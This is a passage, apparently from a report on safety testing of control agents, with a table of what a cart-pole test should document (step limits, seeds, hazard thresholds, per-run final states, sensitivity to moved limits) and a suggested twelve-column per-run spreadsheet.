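| Step limit and the reason for it | To know which late failures the test could miss | Natan and colleagues state their limit of 200 steps; giving the reason is an inference |
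| Starting states and random seeds | To repeat a run and check whether another agent would pass | Betten and colleagues define a test case by its initial state and a key for random events |
| Each threshold and the harm behind it | To judge whether the rule fits their own machine | ISO allows physical limits as criteria for hazardous behaviour; Senczyszyn and colleagues call for linking each hazard to its losses |
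| Final state and smallest distance to each limit, for every run | To tighten a limit or grade near misses | Inference |
| What the simulator did after the first limit | To know whether a fall could have hidden a track exit | Inference |
| Failure counts with each limit moved slightly | To see whether the conclusion survives | Inference |

For cart-pole, most of this fits in a spreadsheet with one row per run and twelve columns: the seed, the four starting values, the number of steps, the four final values and the smallest distance to each of the two limits.
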